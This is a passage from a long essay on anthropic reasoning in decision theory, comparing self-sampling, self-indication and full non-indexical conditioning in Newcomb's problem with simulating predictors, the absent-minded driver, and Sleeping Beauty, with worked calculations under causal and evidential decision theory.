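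Someone who sees $1,000 in the large box and is sure that it is there will take both boxes. But the simulation sees a full box too, so seeing the money doesn't prove that you are the real person. Let x be the probability that you take only the large box when it looks full. The simulation always sees a full box, and the real person sees one with probability x. If you are the simulation, taking only the large box means that the real person finds $1,000x + $1,100(1 − x) on average instead of $100, a gain of $1,000 − $100x. If you are the real person, it costs you $100. Weighting the two by expected visits gives

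($1,000 − $100x) − $100x = $1,000 − $200x,

which is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The only stable policy is therefore to take the large box alone whenever it looks full, and this is also the best advance plan, worth $1,000 against $100 for always taking both.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example shows that the theorem fails if SSA replaces SIA. You are in a bar, planning your drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If you pass both, you spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and you won't remember whether you have already passed one.

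Suppose first that you can't randomise. The best plan is to drive on at every junction, which is worth 1, because exiting at every junction is worth 0. When you reach a junction with this plan, you should think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth half of 4, which is 2, so you want to exit. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox, because you always knew that you would reach a junction and your preferences haven't changed. Planning to exit every time is also unstable, because you would then be sure that you were at the first junction and would want to drive on.

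Now suppose that you can randomise afresh at each junction, driving on with probability x. You get home if you drive on once and then exit, and you reach the motel if you drive on twice. The plan is worth

V(x) = 4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x².

Its slope, 4 − 6x, is zero at x = 2/3, so that is the best plan, and it is worth 4/3. Tossing a coin at each junction would be worth 1.25.

The table shows what you should think at a junction if you are following the best plan.

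| | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits | 1 | 2/3 |
| SIA credence | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| SSA credence | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff if you exit | 0 | 4 |
| Expected payoff if you drive on | 2 | 1 |

Driving on at the first junction is worth 2 because you will then exit for 4 with probability 1/3 and drive on for 1 with probability 2/3. Under SIA, your credence in being at each junction is its expected number of visits divided by the total for both, 5/3. A third of trips end at the first exit and contain one junction, and the rest contain two, so your SSA credence in being at the first junction is 1/3 plus half of 2/3.

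With SIA, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. CDT is indifferent between the two acts, so the best plan is stable.

With SSA, exiting is worth 4/3 and driving on is worth 5/3, so CDT recommends driving on and the best plan isn't stable. This happens because SSA gives a trip past one junction as much total weight as an equally probable trip past two, which puts too much weight on the first junction, where it is better to drive on.

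The policy that is stable with SSA is the x at which the two acts are worth the same. Your credence in being at the first junction is 1 − x/2, and driving on gains 4 − 3x there and loses 3 at the second. Setting the expected gain to zero gives 3x² − 13x + 8 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is x = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. Judged in advance, this policy is worth about 1.316, roughly 1 per cent less than the best plan. SSA does worse in the low-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, where CDT gives up $200 of an expected $2,100.

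A peculiarity of SIA is that the best plan is worth 4/3 at the bar but seems to be worth 8/5 at a junction. Grove and Halpern raised this in reply to the original paper. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) reports their argument that you would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip at the bar but refuse the same offer at the first junction, even though you knew you would get there. The value is higher at a junction because SIA gives double weight to trips that reach both junctions. These trips pay 2 on average, while trips that end at the first exit pay nothing.

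The theorem still holds because it is about the difference between the values of two acts, and that difference has the right sign even though both values are too high. But the high values can mislead a driver who expects to refuse offers. If someone at each junction offered you 1.5 to give up the trip, the best plan would be to accept. Accepting would be stable, as the theorem requires. But refusing and driving on with probability 2/3 would also be stable, because 8/5 is more than 1.5.

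### Why SSA suits EDT better

SSA works well with EDT. When several copies choose alike, a good method has to count the effect of each copy's act once. EDT already does this by treating your act as evidence of what the other copies do. With CDT, the credences have to account for the number of copies, as they do under SIA.

The low-stakes case shows what happens if you count too little or too much. The table gives the expected gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing when M = $3,000 and T = $1,000, for two values of p, assuming that a simulation always chooses as the real person does.

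| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in advance | −$250 | +$200 |
| CDT with SIA | −$200 | +$143 |
| CDT with SSA | −$500 | −$200 |
| EDT with SSA | −$250 | +$200 |
| EDT with SIA | +$200 | +$714 |

CDT with SSA fails to choose the best plan at p = 0.4 because it gives the simulation too little weight. EDT with SIA fails at p = 0.25 because it counts the simulation twice, once as evidence and once in the credences. CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA choose the best plan at both values of p.

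Tewolde and colleagues prove that every best advance plan is stable under EDT with SSA, and that every policy stable under EDT with SSA is also stable under CDT with SIA. Neither statement holds in reverse, so EDT with SSA is the more demanding test. The theorem therefore supports SIA only for people who already accept CDT. Someone who follows EDT could use the same standard of good planning to argue for SSA.

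### Whether you can change one choice and leave the rest alone

The proof assumes that when you consider a different act, you hold fixed what you do on every other visit. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted this, because if some line of reasoning leads you to drive on now, it will presumably occur to you again at the next junction. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" could make you treat a change of mind as a one-off when you know that identical circumstances will recur.

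The game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that a driver at one junction can determine only what happens there. You can coordinate the two choices at the bar, but not afterwards, because you will have forgotten. Piccione and Rubinstein found this assumption plausible but saw no reason to regard it as the only one. On another view, which they attribute to Lipman, the probability you choose now also applies at any later junction but not at any earlier one. The only consistent policy is then to exit with probability 5/9. It is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than CDT achieves with either belief rule.

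Their second example shows that the issue doesn't depend on randomising. You choose left or right twice, without being able to tell the first occasion from the second, and then make a third choice that you can recognise. Going left all three times pays 1, going left and then right twice pays 3, and every other sequence pays nothing. The best plan is to go left every time. Suppose you are following it and face one of the first two choices. If you can change only this choice, going right leaves you with nothing, so you keep to the plan. If you could also settle the third choice now, going right both times would pay 3 if this is the second occasion and nothing if it is the first. You think the two are equally likely, so the expected payoff would be 1.5 and you would abandon the best plan.

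For a causal reasoner facing a predictor, Aumann, Hart and Perry have the stronger argument. A driver might be able to influence their choice at a later junction, perhaps by resolving firmly enough, but a simulation can't pass a resolution on to the real person. It can affect that person only through what the predictor puts in the box. The remaining objection, that your choice is evidence of what your copies will choose, is EDT's general objection to CDT, which anyone who accepts CDT has already rejected.

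Piccione and Rubinstein also worried that the driver's credences depend on the driver's own policy. In standard decision theory, the possible states of the world do not depend on what you do, but you can be at the second junction only if you drove on at the first. They thought one way out might be to stop maximising expected payoffs in such cases. This difficulty doesn't arise in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, since the predictor runs the same number of simulations whatever you choose. It does arise with transparent boxes, where the real person sees a full box only if the simulation didn't take the small one.

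### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that the best advance plan is a stable policy. But a causal reasoner with SIA won't necessarily adopt that plan, because inferior policies can be stable too. If you expect all your copies to follow an inferior policy, CDT may give you no reason to depart from it.

This cannot happen when the total payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each choice. The gain from an act on one visit then doesn't depend on what you do on the others, so the slope of the plan's value is the same at every x and only the best plans are stable. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, finds that in these additive games a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the payoff expected in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. Newcomb's problem with at most one simulation is additive, because the simulation's choice adds M or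 nothing and the real person's choice adds T or nothing. This is why CDT with SIA matched the best plan at every value of p.

Outside this class, stability is at least easier to check than optimality. To check it, you need only the slope of the plan's value at the policy you are considering, whereas showing that a policy is best means comparing it with all the others. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all such problems unless P = NP. Stable policies are easier to find, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes them as well suited to optimisation algorithms, since the gain from a single deviation is a partial derivative of the plan's value.

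The theorem also requires that you can randomise and that your copies do so independently. Without randomising, the driver has no stable policy. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest in this case, since it isn't obvious that a rational person must have a random device. The copies must also share one policy. If two separate agents were equally likely to reach the first junction, and one always exited while the other always drove on, they would average 2, which is more than any single policy can achieve. Copies with identical evidence can't divide the roles this way.

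For Newcomb's problem, the theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only exact copies. The proof adds up the effects of your act at positions where something chooses exactly as you do. If the predictor simulates nobody, yours is the only such position, and the choice of belief rule makes no difference. Many predictors would fall in between, such as one that runs an imperfect simulation, or a twin who reasons much as you do but is more inclined to waver. The theorem doesn't cover them unless you can redescribe what they do as the result of running exact copies of you.

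## The case for self-sampling and the choice of reference class

The theorem gives people who already accept CDT a reason to adopt SIA, but it doesn't show that SIA's credences are correct. Defenders of SSA argue from evidence instead of plans. They say that someone in your position was going to face the boxes whether or not the predictor ran any simulations, so finding yourself in front of the boxes is no reason to think that it ran some.

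### Why facing the boxes may tell you nothing

David Lewis made the best-known argument of this kind in his 2001 reply to Elga about Sleeping Beauty. He held that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, and that waking gives Beauty none, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

Lewis and Elga both thought that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely after tails, and that Beauty's credence in heads should rise by 1/6 when she learns that it is Monday. Elga argued that her credence should then be 1/2, and inferred that it should be 1/3 when she wakes. Lewis started with a credence of 1/2 when she wakes, so he had to accept that it rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. He argued that "it is Monday" is evidence about the future, because it tells Beauty that she is not already in the Tuesday awakening, which happens only after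 tails. He thought that with this evidence she no longer has to match her credence to the coin's known chance.

The same reasoning applies to the predictor. In the low-stakes case, facing the boxes leaves your credence that the predictor runs a simulation at 0.4, which is why SSA gave q = 1/5.

Bostrom supports this with examples from science. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily, because however rarely it evolves, intelligent beings will always find themselves on a planet where it did. If intelligent life would have evolved somewhere whether it evolves easily or rarely, our existence does not favour either hypothesis. If we asked every intelligent species whether life had evolved on its planet, they would all say yes, and we would learn nothing unless we counted the answers. Similarly, everyone who faces the boxes can report that they face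 them, whether the predictor has run a thousand simulations or none.

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as probable. A predictor can produce the same effect. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that it simulates you, but if it does, it runs a trillion simulations. Under SIA, you should be 99.9999 per cent sure that you are a simulation, though you have learned nothing about what the predictor did. Under SSA, your credence stays below one in a million.

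The online essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates the question of how likely you were to exist, given what the world is like, from the question of which observer you would then be. SSA and SIA can both treat every observer as equally likely to be you, but they differ on the first question. Under SSA, your existence was guaranteed as long as the world contained suitable observers, while under SIA it was more likely the more of them the world contained. The essay finds both answers defensible.

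Lewis's argument is more convincing in the Sleeping Beauty problem than in the predictor problem. Beauty wakes at least once however the coin lands, so she knows she was bound to wake. The real person was likewise bound to face the boxes. But a simulation would not have existed if the predictor had decided not to simulate, and since you might be a simulation, you can't be sure you were bound to face them. A halfer can reply that the relevant evidence is only that someone in this position exists, which was certain in advance. This reply is easier to accept if you see the real person and the simulation as one person, as Aaronson does, than if you see them as two, as Neal does.

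### When a causal reasoner with SSA takes one box

Lewis was a halfer who took both boxes, but not because he was a halfer. In his version of CDT, you list the ways the outcome might depend causally on your act and weight each one by your credence in it. Neal quotes a 1981 paper in which Lewis insists that these credences must not be conditional on the act. If you know that the predictor runs exactly one simulation, you might be that simulation, in which case the prize depends on you. A halfer's credence in this possibility is 1/2. Lewis's halfer position and his version of CDT together therefore favour taking one box, by the $499,500 calculated earlier. He took both because he had stipulated that nothing you do now affects the prize.

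More generally, SSA and SIA agree whenever you know how many simulations there are. Suppose the predictor certainly runs n simulations, picks one at random and follows its choice. Either rule gives you a credence of n/(n + 1) that you are a simulation and, if you are, a chance of 1/n that the predictor follows you. CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

[n/(n + 1)] × (M/n) − T/(n + 1) = (M − T)/(n + 1),

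which is positive whenever the prize is larger than the sure sum.

Fixing the number of simulations is enough, even if the predictor sometimes ignores them. Suppose that in the low-stakes case the predictor always runs one simulation, follows it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. You are the simulation with probability 1/2 under either rule. One-boxing is then better by $100, which is half of $1,200 minus half of $1,000. In the original case, where the predictor ran the simulation only if it was going to use it, CDT with SSA favoured two-boxing by $200.

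The real person's prospects are identical in these two versions, and so is the best advance plan. With SSA, a causal reasoner's choice depends on whether the predictor runs simulations that it then ignores, whereas with SIA, CDT recommends one-boxing in both versions. A halfer can say that an ignored simulation is still someone you might be, so it should affect your beliefs. That is reasonable as a claim about belief, but the resulting credences, however sensible they look, can lead CDT to different choices in problems that differ in nothing the real person cares about.

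### Why EDT works with halfing

EDT with halfing endorses every plan that is best in advance. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer and, before them, to Piccione and Rubinstein. To prove it, suppose you are considering an act a and, under EDT, assume that everyone with your evidence will take it too. Let h be a complete history of the episode, P(h) its probability if all of you take a, U(h) its utility, and k(h) the number of times someone in it has your evidence.

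1. Let R be the probability that someone has your evidence at least once. A halfer's credence in each history where this happens is P(h)/R, with no bonus for histories where it happens often.
2. The halfer splits this credence evenly among the k(h) positions you might occupy in that history, so each gets P(h)/(R × k(h)).
3. To value the act, EDT multiplies the credence in each position by the payoff and adds up the results. All the positions in one history have the same payoff, U(h). There are k(h) of them, so together they contribute k(h) × P(h)U(h)/(R × k(h)), which is P(h)U(h)/R.
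4. The value of the act is therefore the sum of P(h)U(h) over all histories that contain your evidence, divided by R.

R does not depend on a, because what you do with this evidence can't affect whether anyone comes to have it. The act a also doesn't affect the histories in which nobody has the evidence. The act with the highest value under EDT is therefore the one that makes the plan best when judged in advance.

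Dividing credence among the copies cancels the effect of choosing for all of them at once. The table shows the calculation for the low-stakes case with p = 0.4, assuming the predictor fills the box half the time when it doesn't simulate.

| Who you might be | Halfer's credence | Average payoff if all copies take one box | Average payoff if all copies take two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and the predictor simulates | 0.2 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
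| The simulation | 0.2 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Real, and the predictor doesn't simulate | 0.6 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Expected payoff | | $2,100 | $1,900 |

These totals are exactly what the two plans are worth in advance.

EDT with halfing also avoids some inferior policies that are stable under CDT with SIA. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, you choose between L, C and R. If you choose L, the same three options come up again, and you can't tell the two occasions apart. You later choose between X and Y. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. Always choosing C and planning on X is worth nothing, but CDT gives you no reason to change, because no single departure from the plan can earn the 5. Under EDT, you would switch to choosing L or R at random on both occasions, which is worth 5/4.

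EDT can still endorse a plan that isn't the best when there is more than one kind of choice. Planning on R and then Y is worth 1, and changing either choice alone doesn't help, but changing both would raise the value to 5/4. In Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, all the copies have the same evidence and face the same choice, so EDT with halfing endorses only the best plans.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that the proof assumes that the agents who act as you do are exactly those with your evidence, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own. Conitzer gives a counterexample in which the first assumption fails.

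The second fails for the selfish agent who, if simulated, would not care what the real person gets. This agent ignores the table's row for the simulation. One-boxing is then worth 0.2 × $3,000 + 0.6 × $1,500 = $1,500 and two-boxing is worth $1,700, so EDT with halfing two-boxes instead of following the best plan. With SIA, the credences in the three rows are 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and one-boxing is worth about $143 more than two-boxing. EDT therefore works better with SIA when the copies are selfish, and SSA suits EDT only when the copies want the same thing.

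### How the reference class changes q

So far, the reference class has contained only the real person and the simulations. SSA allows other classes, which can give very different values of q.

At one extreme, the reference class might exclude the simulations. Then q = 0 and CDT recommends taking both boxes, as in the original problem. Excluding the simulations is reasonable if they have no experiences, but hard to justify if they are conscious. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, Bostrom requires each observer's reference class to include all observers whose experience that observer cannot distinguish from their own.

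The reference class might also include outsiders, who never face the boxes. They could be people who have never heard of the predictor, or even you at other times, because Bostrom eventually applies SSA to "observer-moments" (brief stretches of an observer's life). Suppose there are N outsiders whether or not the predictor runs a simulation.

- If the predictor simulates, which has probability p, the class has N + n + 1 members. Of these, n + 1 face the boxes and n are simulations.
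- If it doesn't simulate, the class has N + 1 members, and only the real person faces the boxes.

Treat yourself as a random draw from the class. The probability that the predictor simulates and you are one of the simulations is pn/(N + n + 1). The probability that it simulates and you face the boxes is p(n + 1)/(N + n + 1), and the probability that it doesn't simulate and you face them is (1 − p)/(N + 1). Since you do face the boxes, q is the first of these probabilities divided by the sum of the other two:

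q = [pn/(N + n + 1)] / [p(n + 1)/(N + n + 1) + (1 − p)/(N + 1)].

Multiplying the top and bottom by (N + 1)(N + n + 1) gives a simpler form:

q = pn(N + 1)/(N + n + 1 + pnN).

With no outsiders, this is pn/(n + 1), the SSA formula used so far. As N grows, it approaches pn/(1 + pn), the SIA formula. The table shows how quickly this happens when the predictor has a 1 per cent chance of running 1,000 simulations.

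| Outsiders in the class (N) | Probability that you are a simulation (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.91 |
| SIA, for comparison | 0.91 |

Outsiders make facing the boxes evidence that the predictor simulates. Without them, everyone in the class faces the boxes whether or not the predictor simulates. With 1,000 outsiders, about half the class faces the boxes if the predictor simulates, but only about one member in 1,000 if it doesn't. Facing the boxes is therefore roughly 500 times as likely if the predictor simulates, which raises the odds that it does from 1:99 to about 5:1.

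Bostrom finds the same pattern in Sleeping Beauty. If Beauty is the only observer who ever exists and her class contains only wakings she can't tell apart, her credence in heads is 1/2. In his version of the experiment, it falls to 2/5 if the class also includes her other moments, such as those after she learns the day. It approaches 1/3 as the number of outsiders grows. He presents this as reconciling the two camps. Thirders are right if the researchers run the experiment many times and all the wakings belong to one class, and halfers are right if there is a single run and nobody else is in the class. But it also means Beauty's credence in the toss can depend on how many unrelated people exist.

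Adding a few outsiders to the reference class can change which choice a decision theory recommends. In the low-stakes case with p = 0.4, CDT with SSA recommends two boxes if there are no outsiders. With two outsiders, q is exactly 1/4 and the choices are equally good. With three, q is about 0.258 and CDT recommends one box, which is the best advance plan. Outsiders can make EDT's recommendation worse. At p = 0.25 the best plan is to take both boxes, and EDT with halfing recommends this when there are no outsiders, but with three it favours one box by about $43. A causal reasoner who uses SSA therefore does best with a very wide class, which makes SSA nearly the same as SIA, while an EDT reasoner needs a class with no outsiders.

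### Whether anything fixes the reference class

In *Observation Selection Theory*, the chapter that sets out his final theory, Bostrom argues that some reference classes are too narrow and others too wide. His example of one that is too narrow is the narrowest class, which halfing uses. Suppose there are three people in three rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On another, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You find that your beard is black, which should favour the first theory by two to one. But if your reference class contains only people with black beards, everyone in it sees a black beard on either theory, so your observation favours neither.

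The same problem arises in cosmology. In a large enough universe, chance events such as the radiation from black holes will occasionally produce a brain with any given experience. Every theory of such a universe then implies that someone observes what we observe. If the reference class contained only observers who share our observations, those observations couldn't be evidence for one of these theories over another, and much of cosmology would be impossible. Bostrom therefore requires the class to include some observers whose observations differ from ours.

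This is a good objection to halfing, but it isn't an argument for SSA over SIA. SIA also favours the first theory by two to one in the beard example, because that theory has twice as many people who could be you.

Bostrom thinks that a reference class can be too wide because including every observer leads to strange predictions. Suppose that Adam and Eve, the first two humans, know that they will have billions of descendants if Eve conceives. If all humans are in one class, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to be the first two of billions, so they can be almost certain that Eve won't conceive. In the Doomsday argument, the same reasoning implies that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. Bostrom doesn't think such conclusions are impossible to accept, but he thinks we can avoid them by letting the class depend on what an observer knows. Adam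 and Eve's descendants know that Eve conceived, so they need not be in the same class as Adam and Eve, who don't know whether she will.

He adds that irrelevant differences shouldn't put observers in separate classes, though he doesn't define which differences are relevant. In the predictor problem, these requirements don't settle whether the class should include outsiders. It seems relevant that outsiders aren't choosing between boxes, which is a reason to leave them out. But a class of everyone alive today would also be wider than halfing's, as required, and it need not include the distant descendants who cause the trouble in the Adam and Eve case. With one or a few simulations, the class without outsiders gives the halfer's q, and the class of everyone alive today gives practically the thirder's.

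Bostrom suspects that some freedom in choosing the reference class will always remain. He compares this choice to that of prior probabilities, where many Bayesians accept that reasonable people can differ. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* treats this arbitrariness as less suspicious than the idea of sampling from a set of observers at all. The comparison with priors is weaker than it looks. A prior is an opinion about what the world is like, and people with different priors usually come to agree as they gather evidence. But two people who agree on every fact about the predictor, the simulations and the outsiders can still put different people in the class, and no further fact would show which was right.

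*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) argues that the reference class should contain exactly those observers you could be, given your background information and the theory you are testing. If your background information includes the fact that you face the boxes, you could only be the real person or a simulation, and q is the halfer's value. If you treat that fact as new evidence, you could have been an outsider, and q moves towards the thirder's value. The proposal explains why people choose different classes, but for this problem it replaces the choice of class with a choice about what to treat as background.

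As a practical test, Bostrom suggests trusting only conclusions that hold for every reasonable reference class. One-boxing at the usual stakes often passes. With at most one simulation, CDT recommends one box for any class that includes the simulation if p is above about 0.2 per cent. If p is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the recommendation depends on the number of outsiders. In the low-stakes case, it depends on that number whenever p is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the test gives no answer in that range.

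### A colour that changes the halfer's mind

Someone who follows EDT might still prefer the narrowest class, since it avoids any choice about outsiders and makes the proof work. But it has a strange consequence. Suppose that in the low-stakes case the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether the real room is red and the simulated room green, or the reverse. Nobody's choice depends on the colour. Your eyes are closed, and as a halfer you assign a probability of 1/5 to being the simulation.

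Now you open your eyes and see red. If the predictor simulates, someone was certain to see red. If it doesn't, there was only an even chance that anyone would. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 therefore become 0.4 and 0.3 before rescaling, and your credence that the predictor simulates rises to 4/7. If it does, you are equally likely to be either copy, so q is now 2/7, the same as under SIA. CDT now recommends one box instead of two. Seeing green would have had the same effect.

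So you knew before looking that your credence would rise whatever you saw. *A challenge for halfers* raises this problem for Sleeping Beauty, calling it "absurdly irrational" for her to keep a credence of 1/2 in heads when she knows that opening her eyes will justify lowering it.

A halfer can avoid the problem by putting everyone who faces the boxes in the reference class, whatever colour they see. The colour is then no evidence about the predictor, and q stays at 1/5. This class also works for EDT if the copies choose alike regardless of colour, because it divides credence among exactly the people who choose alike. But it is no longer the narrowest class, so the halfer has to explain why it should exclude people who don't face the boxes but include people who see a different colour.

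## The case for full non-indexical conditioning

In the last example, a halfer's credence changed because of a colour that had nothing to do with the predictor. Neal's 2006 paper proposes full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), a rule under which such irrelevant details matter a great deal. Under FNC, you update on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories and perceptions, but not on the fact that this person is you. That second fact is indexical, meaning that stating it takes a word like "I", "here" or "now".

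FNC gives the same answer as SIA as long as no two observers are likely to have exactly the same evidence. If the predictor copies you exactly, FNC gives the same answer as halfing instead. So whether FNC leads a causal reasoner to cooperate can depend on how exact the copy is.

### Why leave out who you are

Neal regards both SSA and SIA as ad hoc. SSA needs a reference class, and he thinks the choice of one reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, and that such judgements should not affect beliefs about facts. SIA needs a special premise about what your existence shows. FNC relies only on the ordinary principle that you should condition on all your evidence. Including irrelevant details does no harm, because they do not change the result.

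To apply the rule, you multiply the prior probability of each theory by the probability that someone with your evidence would exist if the theory were true, then rescale the results so they sum to 1. Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. You are one of the subjects. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. That seems wrong, because any sequence would have had the same effect, and because your recruitment should favour a large experiment more strongly. If you update on the fact that you were recruited and got this sequence, the probability rises to 0.095.

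FNC also gives 0.095, but it replaces the indexical fact with details such as your age, your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject has only a tiny chance of matching all of them, so a match is almost exactly 20 times as likely with 20 subjects as with one.

Sleeping Beauty's wakings differ in the same way. On Monday a fly on the wall may crawl upwards and on Tuesday downwards, and her heart rate and blood sugar will affect her thoughts at least slightly. Let ε be the chance that a given waking produces exactly her present experience. After heads, there is one waking and the chance of a match is ε. After tails, there are two, and the chance of at least one match is 2ε − ε². Her credence in heads should therefore be

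ε/(ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε).

If the two wakings were certain to be identical, ε would in effect be 1 and the answer would be 1/2. If they could differ only in the result of one coin toss, the answer would be 2/5. With ten tosses it is 0.3334, and in any realistic version of the experiment it is practically 1/3.

Neal also says that to get 1/2 from all of Beauty's evidence, someone would have to believe that each waking has its own unique essence, which Beauty somehow knows when she wakes. A second waking would then give no second chance of a match, because it would have the wrong essence. Neal sees no reason to believe in such essences. The online essay *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* calls Neal's analysis the only one its author has found that applies probability theory properly, uses legitimate propositions and includes all the relevant information.

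### The Prince and the sailor's child

Neal tests a rule by imagining a companion who has the same information as you and asking whether the two of you would agree. Beauty's companion is a Prince. Researchers wake him on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and erase his memory in between. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should give heads a credence of 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake after tails and had only an even chance of it after heads. Beauty can talk to him and knows everything he knows. If she is a halfer, she has to accept his reasoning as correct for him and still give heads a credence of 1/2 herself.

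The same test works for the predictor. In the low-stakes case, suppose a companion waits in the real room and a simulated companion waits in a simulated room, whether or not the predictor simulates you. Neither companion knows which room they are in. A companion who finds you in their room should raise their probability that the predictor simulates you from 0.4 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 4/7. If the predictor does simulate you, you are equally likely to be in either room, so the companion's probability that you are the simulation is 2/7. This is the SIA value, and it is high enough at these stakes for CDT to recommend one box.

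A defender of SSA can restore agreement by putting Beauty and the Prince in one reference class. Neal calculates that both then assign heads a probability of 2/5, which changes with the number of companions. The test therefore counts against halfing, but not against every version of SSA.

His other example involves no memory loss or duplicates. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a coin and has one child if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. After heads, the mother is the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child, and you don't know which port the guidebook lists first. Your mother had an even chance of having a child after heads and was certain to have one after tails, so you should give heads 1/3. Your mother would give the same answer, and she has no reason to wonder whether she might have been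 the other woman's child. If you then learn that the guidebook lists your port first, you know you would have been born either way, so your credence in heads should rise to 1/2. This corresponds to Beauty learning that it is Monday.

The answer for the sailor's child seems clearly right. A halfer can reply that the two children are different people, either of whom might never have existed, while Beauty is one person who was bound to wake. But a simulation might never have existed either, so this reply helps less in the predictor problem, unless you consider the simulation and the real participant one person.

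### The rule applied to a predictor

Neal's 2006 paper discusses Newcomb's problem without applying FNC to it. He uses the problem to warn that people often grant a thought experiment's fantastic assumption and then reason from everyday premises that the assumption has undermined. He compares it to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which we imagine a person who carries out, in their head, a program that appears to understand Chinese. Anyone who could do this would have computational abilities perhaps a billion times greater than ours, so we can't infer what their mind would contain from what ordinary minds contain. In Newcomb's problem, the fantastic assumption is the accurate predictor, and the everyday premise is that you know you are the real participant.

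He adds that the predictor need not be perfect. A careless assistant might sometimes fill the box wrongly after an accurate simulation, but that would give you no reason to think that you in particular could outwit the predictor. But if errors arose whenever a participant thought of a certain argument, someone who thought of it could expect to be mispredicted.

When a million dollars is at stake, his argument for taking one box doesn't depend on the exact value of q. At lower stakes it does, and we can calculate q from his rule. Let k be the chance that the simulations, if there are any, all share the real participant's evidence exactly. If they don't, suppose that everyone's evidence varies independently and an exact match is rare. Let ε be the chance that any one chooser has exactly your evidence.

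1. If the predictor doesn't simulate, there is one chooser, and someone has your evidence with probability ε.
2. If it simulates and the copying is exact, the probability is still ε, because either everyone has your evidence or nobody does. If the evidence varies, there are n + 1 separate chances, and the probability is about (n + 1)ε.
3. Your evidence therefore favours the world with simulations by a factor of W = k + (1 − k)(n + 1).
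4. Your credence that the predictor simulates becomes pW/(pW + 1 − p). If it does, n of the n + 1 choosers are simulations.

Multiplying the two parts of the last step gives

q = pWn / [(n + 1)(pW + 1 − p)].

At k = 0 this reduces to pn/(1 + pn), the SIA value. At k = 1 it reduces to pn/(n + 1), the value under SSA when the reference class has no outsiders.

The basis for the fraction n/(n + 1) in the last step depends on whether the copying is exact. If the evidence varies, almost certainly only one chooser has yours, and that chooser is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If the copying is exact, everyone has your evidence, and FNC alone doesn't settle which of them you are, because that is an indexical question. Neal mostly confines the rule to cases in which exact duplicates are unlikely. In his 2026 paper, he assumes that your information has no bearing on whether you are real, and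 so gives each of two copies a probability of 1/2. Equal division is a natural assumption to add to FNC, and without it the rule gives no value of q for exact copies.

The table shows the low-stakes case, with M = $3,000, T = $1,000, p = 0.4 and n = 1.

| Chance of exact copying (k) | W | q | CDT's expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.286 | +$143 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.269 | +$77 |
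| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | $0 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.227 | −$91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −$200 |

CDT recommends one-boxing only if k is below 1/2, although one-boxing is the best advance plan at every k. Exact copying removes the extra weight that FNC would otherwise give to the world with more copies. The effect is larger with many simulations. If the predictor has a 1 per cent chance of running 1,000 simulations, q is 0.91 when their evidence varies and 0.01 when it is identical. Even a 1 per cent chance that the evidence varies raises q from 0.01 to 0.10.

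A simulation adds no weight only if it is certain to match you exactly. With one simulation, W is 2 − k, where k is the chance of an exact match, provided that the simulation is as likely as the real participant to have any given evidence. A simulation that differs from you only in which way it sees a fly crawl adds as much weight as one that differs in a thousand ways. This is hard to accept as a fact about evidence. It also means a causal reasoner may stop cooperating because the predictor has improved its copy from nearly perfect to perfect.

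For human participants, k is probably close to 0, because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. FNC and SIA then agree. The prediction can still be very accurate, because a tiny difference in experience need not change anyone's choice. An exact copy could exist if the participant were a program in a sealed artificial environment. Neal asks whether running such a program twice would create one conscious being or two, whether a computer that did every operation twice to catch errors would also create two, and whether the answer matters for anything.

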